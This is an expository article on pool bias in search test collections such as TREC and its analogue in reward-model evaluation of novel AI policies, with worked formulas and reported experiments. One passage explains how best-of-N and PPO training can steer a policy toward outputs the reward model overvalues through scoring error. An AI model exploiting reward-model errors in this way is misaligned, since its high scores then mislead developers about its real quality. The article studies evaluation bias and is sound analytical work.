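# Judging only sampled outputs and the bias against novel policies in reward evaluation

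## Judged pools in search evaluation and in reward evaluation

Information retrieval is the study of systems that find documents in answer to a query. Researchers compare these systems by asking people which documents are relevant. Nobody can judge every document in a large collection, so the judges see only a pool, which usually consists of the top results from several existing systems. A system built later may return documents that nobody has judged, and the usual scoring rule counts those documents as irrelevant. Pool bias is the error in a system's score that arises because the system did not contribute to the pool.

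Developers of AI language models similarly sample outputs from some set of models, have people or other models judge them, and use the judgments to train and test further systems. A model that later answers in a way none of the sampled models did is in roughly the same position as the search engine left out of the pool. How well the comparison holds depends on how each field collects and uses its judgments.

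### Test collections and pooling

A test collection has three parts: a set of documents, a set of information needs (called topics or queries) and a set of relevance judgments recording which documents answer which query (Voorhees, 2007, *TREC*). A retrieval system ranks the documents for each query, and its ranked lists for all the queries make up a run. To score a run, a researcher looks up each returned document in the judgments.

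The design comes from experiments that the librarian Cyril Cleverdon led at Cranfield, England, in the 1960s, with 1,400 documents and 225 queries. Most accounts say that people judged every document against every query, but Robertson (2008), in *On the history of evaluation in IR*, says that the experimenters used manual searches and a citation index to choose which documents to judge. They aimed to find all or nearly all the relevant ones, and critics disputed how close they came. Either way, there were only 315,000 possible query-document pairs.

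Judging every document for every topic became impractical as collections grew. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run a yearly evaluation called TREC since 1992. Harman's *Overview of the First Text Retrieval Conference (TREC-1)* calculates that complete judging for the first round, with 742,611 documents and 100 topics, would have taken over 74 million judgments. At a minute each, one person working nonstop would need about 140 years. Soboroff (2010), in *Test Collection Diagnosis and Treatment*, puts the practical limit for complete judging at ten or twenty thousand documents.

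Judging a random sample of the documents fails for another reason: relevant documents are rare. Suppose a topic has 200 relevant documents in Harman's collection. The TREC-1 judges read about 1,462 documents per topic, and a random sample of that size would contain an average of 0.4 relevant documents.

Pooling gets around this by looking at the top of ranked lists, where relevant documents are likely to be. Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed it in 1975 as part of a plan for an "ideal" test collection. British funders did not pay for the plan, and Robertson recounts that it went unused for more than a decade until TREC took it up.

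1. Each participating group runs its system on every query and submits the ranked lists.
2. For each query, the organizers take the top k documents from each run. The number k is the pool depth, usually 100 in the TREC collections.
3. They merge these documents, delete duplicates and sort what remains by document number, which hides from the judge which system returned a document and how high.
4. One judge per query reads everything in the pool and marks each document relevant or not relevant.
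5. Every document outside the pool counts as not relevant, for the runs that contributed and for any run that somebody scores later.

In TREC-1, the top 100 documents from 33 runs could have included 3,300 different documents per query, and included about 1,279. Harman welcomed the low overlap because a varied pool covers more of the relevant documents. But it can also be read as a sign that adding an unusual system would probably have brought in still more documents. For TREC-8, in 1999, the organizers pooled 71 of 129 runs to depth 100. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) reports that this gave 86,830 judged documents over 50 queries, which is about 1,700 per query, or a third of one percent of the collection.

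Soboroff calls the fifth step the pooling assumption and says of it, "Clearly it is not true." Comparisons between systems can still be valid, because they require only that the missed relevant documents be few, or at least spread evenly over the kinds of system that people will want to compare. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) states the underlying assumption that all effective systems will find a similar set of relevant documents. When they don't, the judged relevant documents are a skewed sample of all the relevant ones, which is how Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) define bias in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*. They traced one such skew to pools filled with documents containing the words of the query's title. One run that searched differently would have lost 23% of its score had it not contributed to that pool, compared with average losses of around 1% in several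 older collections.

In *Building Reusable Test Collections*, Voorhees calls a collection fair if it has no bias against the systems that helped to build it, and reusable if it is also fair to systems that did not. A fair collection that is not reusable can therefore be biased against a new system.

### Three measures

Precision at 10 is the share of a run's first ten documents that are relevant. If four of the ten were judged relevant, the measured precision is 0.4. If two of the other six are also relevant but were never judged, the true precision is 0.6, and the 0.2 difference is pool bias.

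Average precision (AP) also rewards a run for ranking relevant documents early and for finding all of them. With R relevant documents for the query,

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i} P(i)\,\text{rel}(i),$$

where P(i) is the precision over the first i documents and rel(i) is 1 if the document at rank i is relevant and 0 otherwise. Take a query with four known relevant documents and a run that places three of them at ranks 1, 3 and 6 and misses the fourth. The precisions are 1, 2/3 and 1/2, the missed document adds zero, and AP is 2.17/4, or 0.54. Now let the unjudged document at rank 2 be relevant as well. With a judgment for it, R becomes 5 and AP rises to 0.73. MAP, the figure that most TREC studies report, is the mean of AP over the queries.

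Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same systems. It is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. If one set of judgments ranks four systems A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, B, D, C, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs and tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

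Tau can stay high even when one system's rank changes a lot, which matters for novel systems. Voorhees and colleagues ranked 134 runs, which makes 8,911 pairs. If one run fell forty places and the rest kept their order, tau would still be 0.99. A high tau is therefore good evidence that a set of judgments treats most systems alike, but weak evidence about how it treats an unusual one.

### From preference labels to a reward model

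The counterpart in reward evaluation starts with a policy, an AI model treated as a distribution over outputs given a prompt. Developers sample two or more outputs for a prompt and ask a judge which is better. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes several ways of doing this. Some teams collected rankings of a group of responses, some collected scores from 1 to 5 for six or more responses and then a ranking, and some showed a single pair. The result is usually a list of triples, each with a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻.

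Preference labels are less definitive than an answer key. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeler may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Relevance judgments have the same problem, but a TREC judge marks each document separately as relevant or not, while a preference label records only that the annotator preferred one response to another.

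A reward model turns the comparisons into a score r(x, y) for any response to any prompt. It is usually a language model with an added output layer that gives a single number. The standard way to fit it assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers one response depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

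Scores of 2 and 1 give the first response a 73% chance. Training adjusts the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

over the triples. If the chosen response has the score of 2, this loss is 0.31; if the scores are the wrong way round, it is 1.31.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to one prompt changes no predicted preference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a proposition. It follows that the raw score has no absolute meaning. The formula also does not directly constrain the score of a response that appears in no triple. That score depends on whatever pattern the model learned elsewhere.

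Developers then use the scores to get better outputs. Best-of-N leaves the policy as it is: it samples N outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy itself. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes outputs that scored better than expected more likely, in small steps. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀, so that the quantity to maximize is

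$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where KL measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one and β sets the price of moving. If the judged outputs came from π₀ or something close to it, the penalty is in effect a limit on how novel the policy may become.

### What a fixed set of judged outputs is for

Developers put judged outputs to three different uses, and pool bias can enter each by its own route.

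Scoring policies directly is the use closest to TREC. The judged outputs become an answer key or a checklist of points that a good answer should contain, and a new policy earns credit by matching it. Nugget-based test collections in retrieval are similar. *IR System Evaluation using Nugget-based Test Collections* criticizes the Cranfield approach for recording relevant information as whole documents. The nugget approach instead records pieces of information, which a system can supply in any document. Bias arises when the key contains only what the sampled models happened to say. For the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) use for a different purpose in *RewardBench 2*, a key compiled from samples containing only red and green would mark indigo wrong. A key that comes from outside the samples, such as a program that checks whether an answer avoids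 the letter u, does not have this bias because it does not depend on a pool.

A reward model can score later outputs that match nothing in its judged set, but it does so using what it learned about the differences between chosen and rejected responses from the sampled policies. If those policies all wrote long answers with headings, the comparisons would hold little information about terse answers, and a terse answer's score would depend on accidents of training. This resembles the title-word skew that Buckley and colleagues measured, but the parallel is an inference, because their experiment concerned documents and contained no reward model.

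Testers check a reward model against held-out judgments by counting how often it gives the highest score to the best of several responses to a prompt. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, with responses that come mostly from 20 AI models and some written by people. Most prompts have one correct and three incorrect responses, so guessing gives 25%. The benchmark scores reward models, not policies. It can put a policy at a disadvantage only later, if a developer trusts the accuracy figure for outputs unlike those in the test. Filtering narrows the pool further. For the questions about factual accuracy, Malik and colleagues had two language models judge each response and assigned a label only where both agreed. This makes the labels cleaner but probably removes some of the responses that a reward model would find hardest.

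### Correspondences

| Search evaluation | Reward evaluation | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Prompt | Close |
| Document | Output | Documents exist beforehand; a policy creates its outputs |
| Run | Policy, seen through its sampled outputs | A run is a fixed list; a policy gives new outputs on each draw |
| Relevance judgment | Preference label, or a mark of right or wrong | Relevance is absolute, preference relative |
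| Pool | Judged set of sampled outputs | Close |
| Pool depth | Responses per prompt | Depth k takes a system's k best guesses; k samples are random draws |
| System outside the pool | Novel policy | Close |
| Unjudged document, counted as not relevant | Unjudged output, scored by the reward model | Poor |

The pools differ greatly in size, which the row on pool depth doesn't show. TREC-8 judges read about 1,700 documents per query, while preference data sets often have two responses per prompt and RewardBench 2 mostly has four. AI developers instead spread their effort over many more prompts, which helps a reward model generalize across prompts but leaves the range of possible answers to each prompt almost unexplored.

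### Where the likeness fails

Even an unusual new search engine can only return documents from the same finite collection, so a deep pool will already contain many of its top results. *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (Gienapp, Scells and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model as ranking the infinite set of all possible texts. With only two plausible choices at each of 100 words, there are already about 10³⁰ versions of one short answer. Almost every output of a new policy is therefore unjudged, and so is almost every fresh output of a policy that contributed to the pool. Counting unjudged outputs as bad would give nearly every policy a score of zero. Very short answers are the exception, since many policies will produce the same number or letter. Average precision is also hard to apply because it divides by the number of relevant items. *The Infinite Index* (2022)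 makes that objection for image generators, where the set of highly relevant pictures may be infinite. Evaluators of AI outputs therefore need to measure how much an output resembles the judged ones instead of only checking whether it was judged, and retrieval research has no standard measure of that resemblance.

Pooled search evaluation scores unjudged documents as zero, whereas a reward model extrapolates to unjudged outputs. Extrapolating must often be better than assigning zero, or reward models would be useless on new text, but the direction of its error is unknown. Scoring unjudged documents as zero can make a novel search engine's precision at 10 too low but never too high. A reward model may undervalue or overvalue an unfamiliar output, and the score doesn't show which. Pooling is therefore biased against novel search engines, but only experiments can settle whether reward models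 are biased against novel policies or in favor of them.

Finally, AI developers train policies against the scorer. TREC participants submit their runs before anyone judges the pool, so a run cannot exploit gaps in the judgments. The difference is one of degree, because researchers do tune later systems on old collections. Best-of-N and PPO both search for high scores, and a high score can come from a good output or from a scoring error. If 16 outputs are equally good and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed around zero, the output that best-of-16 selects will have an expected error of 1.8 standard deviations in its favor. With 100 outputs the figure is 2.5. Errors that would cancel out in an average over outputs turn into overvaluation when a method selects outputs by score, and training can move a policy toward the unjudged text that the reward model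 overvalues most.

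## How a score treats items nobody has judged

The size and direction of pool bias depend on how the evaluator treats unjudged items. Every rule for scoring them involves a guess about their quality, even one that seems to avoid guessing. Simple algebra gives the error each guess introduces, and retrieval researchers have tried several of the rules on real systems.

### The error under each rule

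Let u be the share of a system's results that nobody has judged, p the share of good items among its judged results, and q the share of good items among its unjudged results. The system's true success rate is

$$T = (1-u)\,p + u\,q.$$

The evaluator knows u and p but not q.

| Rule for unjudged items | Score | Error (score minus truth) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as bad | (1−u)p | −uq |
| Delete them | p | u(p−q) |
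| Predict that a share q′ of them are good | (1−u)p + uq′ | u(q′−q) |

Counting unjudged items as bad amounts to predicting q′ = 0, and deleting them amounts to predicting q′ = p. All three rules are therefore predictions, but the first two fix the answer in advance. Reward models belong in the last row, as do the classifiers that Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues used to fill in missing relevance judgments in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*.

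Deletion flatters a system whose unjudged items are worse than its judged ones and penalizes a system whose unjudged items are better.

Suppose nobody has judged 40% of a new system's results, and half of the judged ones are good, so u = 0.4 and p = 0.5. An older system, whose results have all been judged, scores 0.45.

| | Unjudged items mostly bad (q = 0.3) | Unjudged items mostly good (q = 0.7) |
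|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Score if unjudged items count as bad | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Score if the evaluator deletes them | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fully judged rival | 0.45 | 0.45 |

When q = 0.3, the rival is better, but deletion ranks the new system first. When q = 0.7, the new system is better, but counting unjudged items as bad ranks it second. Neither rule uses q, so each gives the same score in both columns and must get the order wrong in one of them. The two systems tie at q = 0.375, so a prediction q′ gives the right order if it falls on the same side of 0.375 as q, even if it is far from q.

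A rule with a smaller error can still rank the systems wrongly. With q = 0.3, deleting unjudged items gives an error of 0.08 and counting them as bad gives an error of 0.12, yet only counting them as bad ranks the systems correctly. Deletion gives the closer score whenever q is more than half of p.

Counting unjudged items as bad would preserve the order of two systems with the same u and q, but u is close to zero for a system that contributed to the pool. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) objects that neither simple rule treats new and initial systems equally.

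### Bpref and condensed lists

Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed a measure that ignores unjudged documents. Its name is bpref, short for binary preference, and it depends on how often a system ranks judged non-relevant documents above relevant ones. For a query with R known relevant documents,

$$\text{bpref} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\left(1-\frac{|n \text{ ranked higher than } r|}{R}\right),$$

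where r runs over the relevant documents that the system retrieved and n over the first R judged non-relevant ones. For queries with only one or two relevant documents this is too coarse, so Buckley and Voorhees ran their experiments with a variant, bpref-10, which replaces R by 10 + R inside the brackets and in the limit on n.

The run in the earlier example has relevant documents at ranks 1, 3 and 6 and an unjudged document at rank 2, and it misses a fourth relevant document. Suppose the documents at ranks 4 and 5 were judged non-relevant. The relevant documents at ranks 1 and 3 have no judged non-relevant documents above them, so each adds 1. The one at rank 6 has two above it, so it adds 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. Bpref is therefore 2.5/4, or 0.63. Adding ten more unjudged documents anywhere in the list would not change this score.

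To test the measure, Buckley and Voorhees took three TREC collections with between 73 and 124 runs each and randomly discarded judgments to make 16 smaller sets, from 90% of the original judgments down to 1%. They removed relevant and non-relevant documents at the same rate. They then compared each measure's ranking of the runs with its ranking under all the judgments, and treated the two as equivalent if Kendall's tau was above 0.9. For bpref-10, tau stayed above 0.9 until half the judgments were gone in the noisiest collection, and until three quarters were gone in TREC-8. Tau fell faster for MAP.

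But random thinning favors any measure that skips unjudged documents. The documents that lose their judgments have the same mix of good and bad as the ones that keep them, so on average q equals p and the deletion error u(p−q) is zero. A novel search engine's unjudged documents are not a random sample, because they lack judgments only when none of the pooled systems ranked them high enough.

Buckley and Voorhees warned that a good and sufficiently novel system might retrieve documents for different reasons from the pooled systems, and so might return more non-relevant documents that nobody had judged. Those documents would not lower its bpref score. They found some reassurance in the fact that bpref agreed with MAP across all 124 TREC-8 runs, though only 70 of them had contributed to the pool. This is weak evidence, since MAP used the same pool and the two measures could share an error. Buckley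 and Voorhees asked for more investigation before anyone relied on bpref for novel systems.

A condensed list is a simpler way to skip unjudged documents. The researcher deletes them from the ranking, moves the remaining documents up and applies an ordinary measure. Average precision on a condensed list is written AP′. In the example, the three relevant documents move to ranks 1, 2 and 5, where the precisions are 1, 1 and 3/5, so AP′ is 0.65. Ordinary AP was 0.54, and would have been 0.73 if a judge had found the unjudged document originally at rank 2 relevant. If the judge had found it non-relevant, 0.54 would have been correct and AP′ would have been 0.11 too high.

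*A Further Note on Alternatives to Bpref* (Sakai and Kando, 2007) points out that bpref is nearly the same as AP′. Both subtract a penalty for each judged non-relevant document above a relevant one. AP′ divides the penalty by the relevant document's position in the condensed list, while bpref divides it by R, the number of relevant documents for the query. If a query has 100 relevant documents and a system ranks a judged non-relevant document first and a relevant one second, the relevant document adds 0.5 to the sum in AP′ and 0.99 in bpref. Bpref therefore barely penalizes mistakes at the top of the list, where searchers look first.

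Sakai and Kando repeated the thinning experiment on two TREC and two Japanese-organized (NTCIR) collections, and also counted how many pairs of systems differed significantly at the 5% level under each measure. The TREC 2003 data had 16 runs, and so 120 pairs. With all the judgments, 77 pairs differed significantly under AP and 77 under AP′. With a tenth of the judgments, 63 still did under AP′, 47 under bpref and only 13 under ordinary AP. Some of the differences found with fewer judgments were absent from the full data and may have been spurious. In one of the NTCIR collections, this was true of 10 of the 39 differences found with bpref.

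These are large gains for deleting unjudged items over counting them as bad, but they again come from discarding judgments at random. In *On the Robustness of Information Retrieval Metrics to Biased Relevance Assessments*, Sakai (2009) used a more realistic test, cutting the number of systems in the pool and the number of documents taken from each. AP′ and two other condensed-list measures were then not necessarily better than the ordinary versions. AP′ still generally beat bpref, so there is little reason to prefer bpref in either setting.

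In a later lecture, *Metrics, Statistics, Tests*, Sakai (2013) summarized the two rules as treating unjudged documents as non-relevant or as nonexistent. The first rule underestimates systems that did not contribute to the pool, and the second overestimates them. In the notation above, we would expect this pattern when q lies between zero and p, meaning that a new system's unjudged documents are worse than its judged ones but still have some value.

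### Upper and lower bounds

An evaluator can also report a range, counting every unjudged item as bad for the lower end and as good for the upper end. For a plain success rate, the range runs from (1−u)p to (1−u)p + u, so its width is u. In the worked cases it runs from 0.30 to 0.70 whatever q is. The range contains the true rate in both cases, but it also contains the rival's 0.45, so the evaluator can't tell which system is better.

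Rank-biased precision (RBP), which Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Rank-biased precision for measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, introduced, makes such a range easy to compute for ranked lists. It assumes a searcher who reads the first result and then moves from each result to the next with a fixed probability φ. The score is

$$\text{RBP} = (1-\phi)\sum_{i}\text{rel}(i)\,\phi^{\,i-1}.$$

An unjudged document at rank i could add anything from zero to (1−φ)φ^(i−1) to the score. The sum of these maximum amounts over all unjudged ranks is the residual, which serves the same purpose as u but gives more weight to the top ranks. With φ = 0.8, the example run scores 0.39 and the unjudged document at rank 2 gives a residual of 0.16, so the score could be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.55. At rank 10, the same document would add only 0.03 to the residual.

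Researchers usually average scores over many queries, and averaging the lower and upper bounds separately keeps the range wide. Park, in *Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Precision*, showed that if each unjudged document is relevant with the same probability q, the expected score is the lower bound plus q times the residual. The random variation around that score shrinks as the number of queries grows. With φ = 0.8 and no judgments below rank 10, the residual is 0.107. If q is 0.2, then by Park's formula the unjudged documents contribute between about 0.017 and 0.025 to the average score over 50 queries, with 95% confidence.

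This large apparent improvement assumes that the evaluator knows q, but q is unknown for a novel system. If q is really 0.5, the contribution is about 0.054, far outside the interval, and more queries would only tighten the interval around the wrong value. Park also simulated systems that tend to rank relevant documents first, and found that the unjudged tail contributes less in those systems.

RBP has its own drawbacks. Sakai and Kando showed that with φ = 0.95 a perfect ranking scores 0.40 for a query with 10 relevant documents and 0.99 for a query with 100, so queries with many relevant documents dominate an average. In their thinning test with a tenth of the judgments, RBP separated 26 of the 120 pairs with φ = 0.95 and six with φ = 0.8. However, they used only the lower end of the range, so the result tests counting unjudged documents as bad more than it tests reporting a range.

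### Bootstrapped scores

In *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents* (2023), Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues compared deletion and bounds with their own method. They used nDCG, which adds up credit for each document according to its relevance grade, gives less credit at lower ranks, and divides the total by that of an ideal ordering of the judged documents.

Bounds can fail for a measure such as nDCG, which divides by the score of the ideal ordering. Suppose a system returns two documents, the first with grade 1 and the second unjudged, and the pool holds no other relevant documents. Counting the second as grade 0 gives an nDCG of 1.00. If its true grade is 2, the ideal ordering would put it first, and the true nDCG is 0.80, which is below the supposed lower bound. Bounds guaranteed to hold would run from 0.09 to 1.00 here, a range too wide to be of much use.

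Their method fills in the missing grades by lottery:

1. For each unjudged document in the system's top ten, draw a grade at random. The odds come from the grades in the pool, from the grades of the system's own judged documents, or from an average of the two.
2. Take that grade away from a judged document that the system did not return, so that the ideal ordering stays the same. If no such document has the grade, use the next lower one available.
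3. Compute nDCG, and repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times.

The most frequent score becomes the estimate, and the 95th percentile can serve as a tighter upper bound. Inferred AP also accounts for missing judgments statistically, by estimating a score from a random sample of judgments, but it needs sampling probabilities that a new system's documents may not have.

Fröbe and colleagues first simulated missing judgments by removing the documents that only one research group had contributed and then rescoring that group's runs. They did this for Robust04, an older collection with very deep pools, and for two collections of web pages. The error columns below give the root-mean-square error of the estimated nDCG, a measure of typical error that gives large errors extra weight. The bootstrap column uses the averaged odds.

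| Collection | Relevant share of the unjudged documents | Count as bad | Delete | Give the best grades available | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust04 | 4% | 0.058 | 0.068 | 0.210 | 0.056 |
| ClueWeb09 | 20% | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.338 | 0.074 |
| ClueWeb12 | 33% | 0.113 | 0.092 | 0.307 | 0.083 |

Deleting unjudged documents gave a closer score than counting them as bad only on ClueWeb12, where they were most often relevant. This agrees with the algebra, in which deletion gives the closer score when q is large relative to p. Deletion's errors were mostly overestimates on all three collections. Bootstrapping had the lowest error on every collection, but by only 0.002 on the first two. On ClueWeb09 it ranked systems less accurately than counting unjudged documents as bad, with a Kendall's tau of 0.72 against the true ranking, compared with 0.82.

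The ranges were reliable but left many pairs of systems unranked. When the simple bounds ranked one system above another on a ClueWeb12 query, they were right 99.8% of the time, but they recovered only 55% of the true orderings. Replacing the upper bound with the bootstrapped 95th percentile raised that share to 67%, and the rankings were still right 99% of the time.

They also had one real case, in which three dense retrieval models searched the TREC-COVID collection after its judges had finished. These models match queries and documents by numerical representations of their meaning instead of shared words. Other researchers later judged the documents the models returned, so the true scores are available. They compared the models with the best run from the first round of TREC-COVID, which had judgments for all its top documents and scored 0.679.

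| Model | Unjudged in top ten | Count as bad | Delete | Bootstrap | Simple bounds | True nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 22% | 0.652 | 0.772 | 0.747 | 0.652–0.853 | 0.735 |
| ColBERT | 17% | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.680–0.826 | 0.734 |
| TAS-B | 41% | 0.481 | 0.705 | 0.633 | 0.481–0.871 | 0.555 |

Both reversals from the worked cases appear here. Counting ANCE's unjudged documents as bad put it behind the rival even though it was better, while deleting unjudged documents put TAS-B ahead even though it was worse. Bootstrapping placed all three models on the correct side of 0.679.

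ANCE and TAS-B also differ in q. Dividing the shortfall under the first rule by the unjudged share gives roughly 0.37 for ANCE and 0.18 for TAS-B, though these figures are only a rough guide because nDCG is not a plain success rate. TAS-B had almost twice as many unjudged documents, and they were about half as good, so no single correction would have suited both models.

Fröbe and colleagues write that bootstrapping gave the best estimates in all cases, but their figures for TAS-B don't support this. Over all queries, bootstrapping overestimated TAS-B's score by 0.078, while counting unjudged documents as bad underestimated it by 0.074. On the queries where a quarter to a half of TAS-B's results lacked judgments, counting them as bad gave the true score of 0.597, while bootstrapping gave 0.847. Bootstrapping assumes that unjudged documents resemble judged ones, which was not true of TAS-B's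 results on those queries.

### The same rules for AI outputs

All of these experiments scored documents, so their results carry over to AI outputs only by inference. The algebra, however, applies to any score that averages over items. A good output could be one that a judge would mark correct or would prefer to a fixed reference answer.

The main difference is the size of u, which for a new policy that writes long answers may be close to 100% even if the evaluator accepts close paraphrases as judged. Suppose u is 0.95 and p is 0.5:

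- Counting unjudged outputs as bad, as a strict answer key does, gives 0.025.
- Deletion gives 0.50, but the figure describes only the 5% of outputs that resemble those of older models. It may say very little about the new policy. An evaluator deletes in this way, perhaps without noticing, by dropping the answers that a key or a grading program cannot match.
- Bounds give 0.025 to 0.975.
- Bootstrapping would give the new outputs the grades of old ones, which assumes away the novelty in question.
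- A reward model gives 0.025 + 0.95q′, so nearly the whole score is extrapolation.

Prediction is therefore the only one of these rules that can usefully score a very novel policy, and its error is almost q′ − q. When two policies are compared, their errors partly cancel if both are equally unfamiliar. Suppose a reward model overrates unjudged outputs by 0.1 on average, and compare the new policy with an older one for which u is 0.2. The new policy's score rises by 0.095 and the older one's by 0.02, which gives the new policy an unearned lead of 0.075. If the reward model underrates unjudged outputs by the same amount, the new policy trails by 0.075. Training against the reward model can make q′ − q larger.

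An evaluator can at least report u for each policy, which is already common advice in retrieval. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an overview of TREC-COVID, notes that researchers can easily find the unjudged documents in their own runs. If two runs have similar numbers of unjudged documents, comparisons are stable for most measures. If the numbers differ a lot, the overview recommends using measures that tolerate missing judgments, or requiring a larger difference in scores before concluding that one run is better. For AI outputs, the evaluator would also have to say what counts as judged, for example an identical final answer or a match with every point on a checklist, because u depends on that choice.

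Reporting u needs no new judgments, and it shows how much of a score is a guess. If deletion gives a success rate of 0.50, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70 when u is 0.4, but only from 0.475 to 0.525 when u is 0.05. But u doesn't show whether the score is too high or too low. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) notes that the real issue is bias, and that even a high unjudged share is not bad in itself. The two worked cases have the same u and the same p, but their true success rates are 0.42 and 0.58. Somebody has to judge some of the unjudged items to tell the two cases apart.

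## Experiments that leave one system out of the pool

Retrieval researchers can estimate pool bias without any new judging. They take a system that contributed to the pool, rescore it as if it had not, and measure how far its score falls.

### Removing a run's own finds

The test goes back to Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable Are The Results Of Large-scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, and Buckley and colleagues call it the "leave out uniques" test:

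1. Score a pooled run with all the judgments.
2. Delete the judgments of the relevant documents that only this run brought into the pool.
3. Score the run again. The deleted documents now count as non-relevant, as they would have if nobody had submitted the run.
4. Put the judgments back, repeat the procedure for every other pooled run, and average the changes.

Research groups often submit several variants of one system, and the variants return many of the same documents. If two variants found a document, leaving out only one of them does not remove it from the pool. A stricter version of the test therefore deletes every relevant document that came only from one group's runs.

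The run in the earlier example placed three of four relevant documents at ranks 1, 3 and 6, for an AP of 0.54. Suppose no other run returned the document at rank 3. Deleting its judgment leaves the run with two of three known relevant documents, at ranks 1 and 6, and its AP falls to 0.44. Other runs' scores rise because there are fewer known relevant documents to find. A run with two of the remaining three at ranks 1 and 2 would rise from 0.50 to 0.67 and overtake the first run. The published figures count only the change in a run's own score, so they can understate the effect on its rank.

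| Collection | Average change in score | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-3 | 2.2% | |
| TREC-5 | 0.5% | |
| TREC-8 | 0.8% | |
| TREC-8 small web | 1.8% | |
| TREC-9 web | 1.1% | |
| TREC-8 cross-language | 6.3% | |
| TREC 2001 cross-language | 8.0% | |
| TREC 2004 terabyte | 9.6% | 45.5% |
| TREC 2005 terabyte | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| TREC 2005 AQUAINT | 3.2% | 23% |

Buckley and colleagues assembled these figures. The first two are Zobel's and come from the version of the experiment that removes the documents found by a single run. Changes of around 1% are no bigger than those from using different judges or a different subset of topics, so researchers regarded the main TREC collections as reusable. The cross-language collections did worse because few groups took part in some of the languages.

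A pool can miss many relevant documents even when leaving out one system changes the results only slightly. Carterette, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2010) note in *Measuring the Reusability of Test Collections* that Zobel found pools could miss up to half of the relevant documents without seriously affecting the order of the systems. A NIST summary attributes this to the missed documents being spread roughly evenly across systems, though very unevenly across topics.

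Voorhees describes a version that compares whole rankings. It removes the documents that only one team found, rescores every run, and reports Kendall's tau between the original and new rankings, along with the largest drop in rank among that team's runs. She found a 2017 TREC collection less reusable than hoped because it had too few judgments.

### The AQUAINT collection

TREC built the AQUAINT collection in 2005 from 1,033,461 newswire articles, and its organizers expected the pool to be good. The 50 runs that contributed to it were more varied than usual, and some involved human searchers. The judges read the top 55 documents from each run instead of the usual 100, but simulations on older collections had suggested this would do little harm. The 50 topics came from an earlier collection about half the size.

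Chris Buckley, who was first author on the later study, designed one run to exploit the recycled topics. For each topic, he picked the 250 words that occurred most often in the documents that judges had marked relevant in the older collection. He had his system tune the weights of those words until the queries worked almost perfectly on the old documents, with a MAP of 0.90. On the new documents, the queries scored 0.266, slightly above the median.

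This ordinary run put 2,750 documents into the pool, and about 405 of them were relevant documents that no other run had contributed. No run in TREC's major ad hoc collections had ever had such a high share. Earlier runs that contributed many unique relevant documents tended to be among the best, usually because a person had removed bad results beforehand. Without the relevant documents that only it contributed, Buckley's run would have had a MAP of 0.202. Buckley and colleagues report a 23% loss, though the rounded scores imply 24%. The next largest loss was 12%, for the best run in the pool, and no other run lost more than 8%. The average loss was 3.2%, so the average alone would not have revealed the problem.

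To find the cause, Buckley and colleagues measured how often the words of a topic's title occurred in a set of documents. Their measure, titlestat, is

$$\text{titlestat} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{w}\frac{|C_w|}{\min(|C|,\,\text{df}_w)},$$

where t is the number of title words, C is the set of documents, C_w is the subset that contains the title word w, and df_w is the number of documents in the whole collection that contain w. The minimum keeps a very rare word from dragging the figure down. If a title has two common words, and eight of ten documents contain the first and four contain the second, titlestat is 0.6. The final figure is an average over topics.

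For the known relevant documents, titlestat was 0.588 in the older collection and 0.719 in AQUAINT. It was higher in AQUAINT for 48 of the 50 topics.

The proposed explanation is crowding. Reasonable search engines rank documents containing the topic's title words first. A larger collection has more of these documents, but judges can still read only about the same number, so they fill the pool and displace relevant documents that use other words. In the older collection, the share of title words and the chance of relevance had both dropped steeply before rank 55. In AQUAINT, both were still high at rank 55, where the judges stopped. Judges marked 17.4% of the AQUAINT pool relevant, compared with 5.5% of the older one, which also suggests that they stopped well before the relevant documents ran out. Topics with few known relevant documents showed the effect as much as topics with many.

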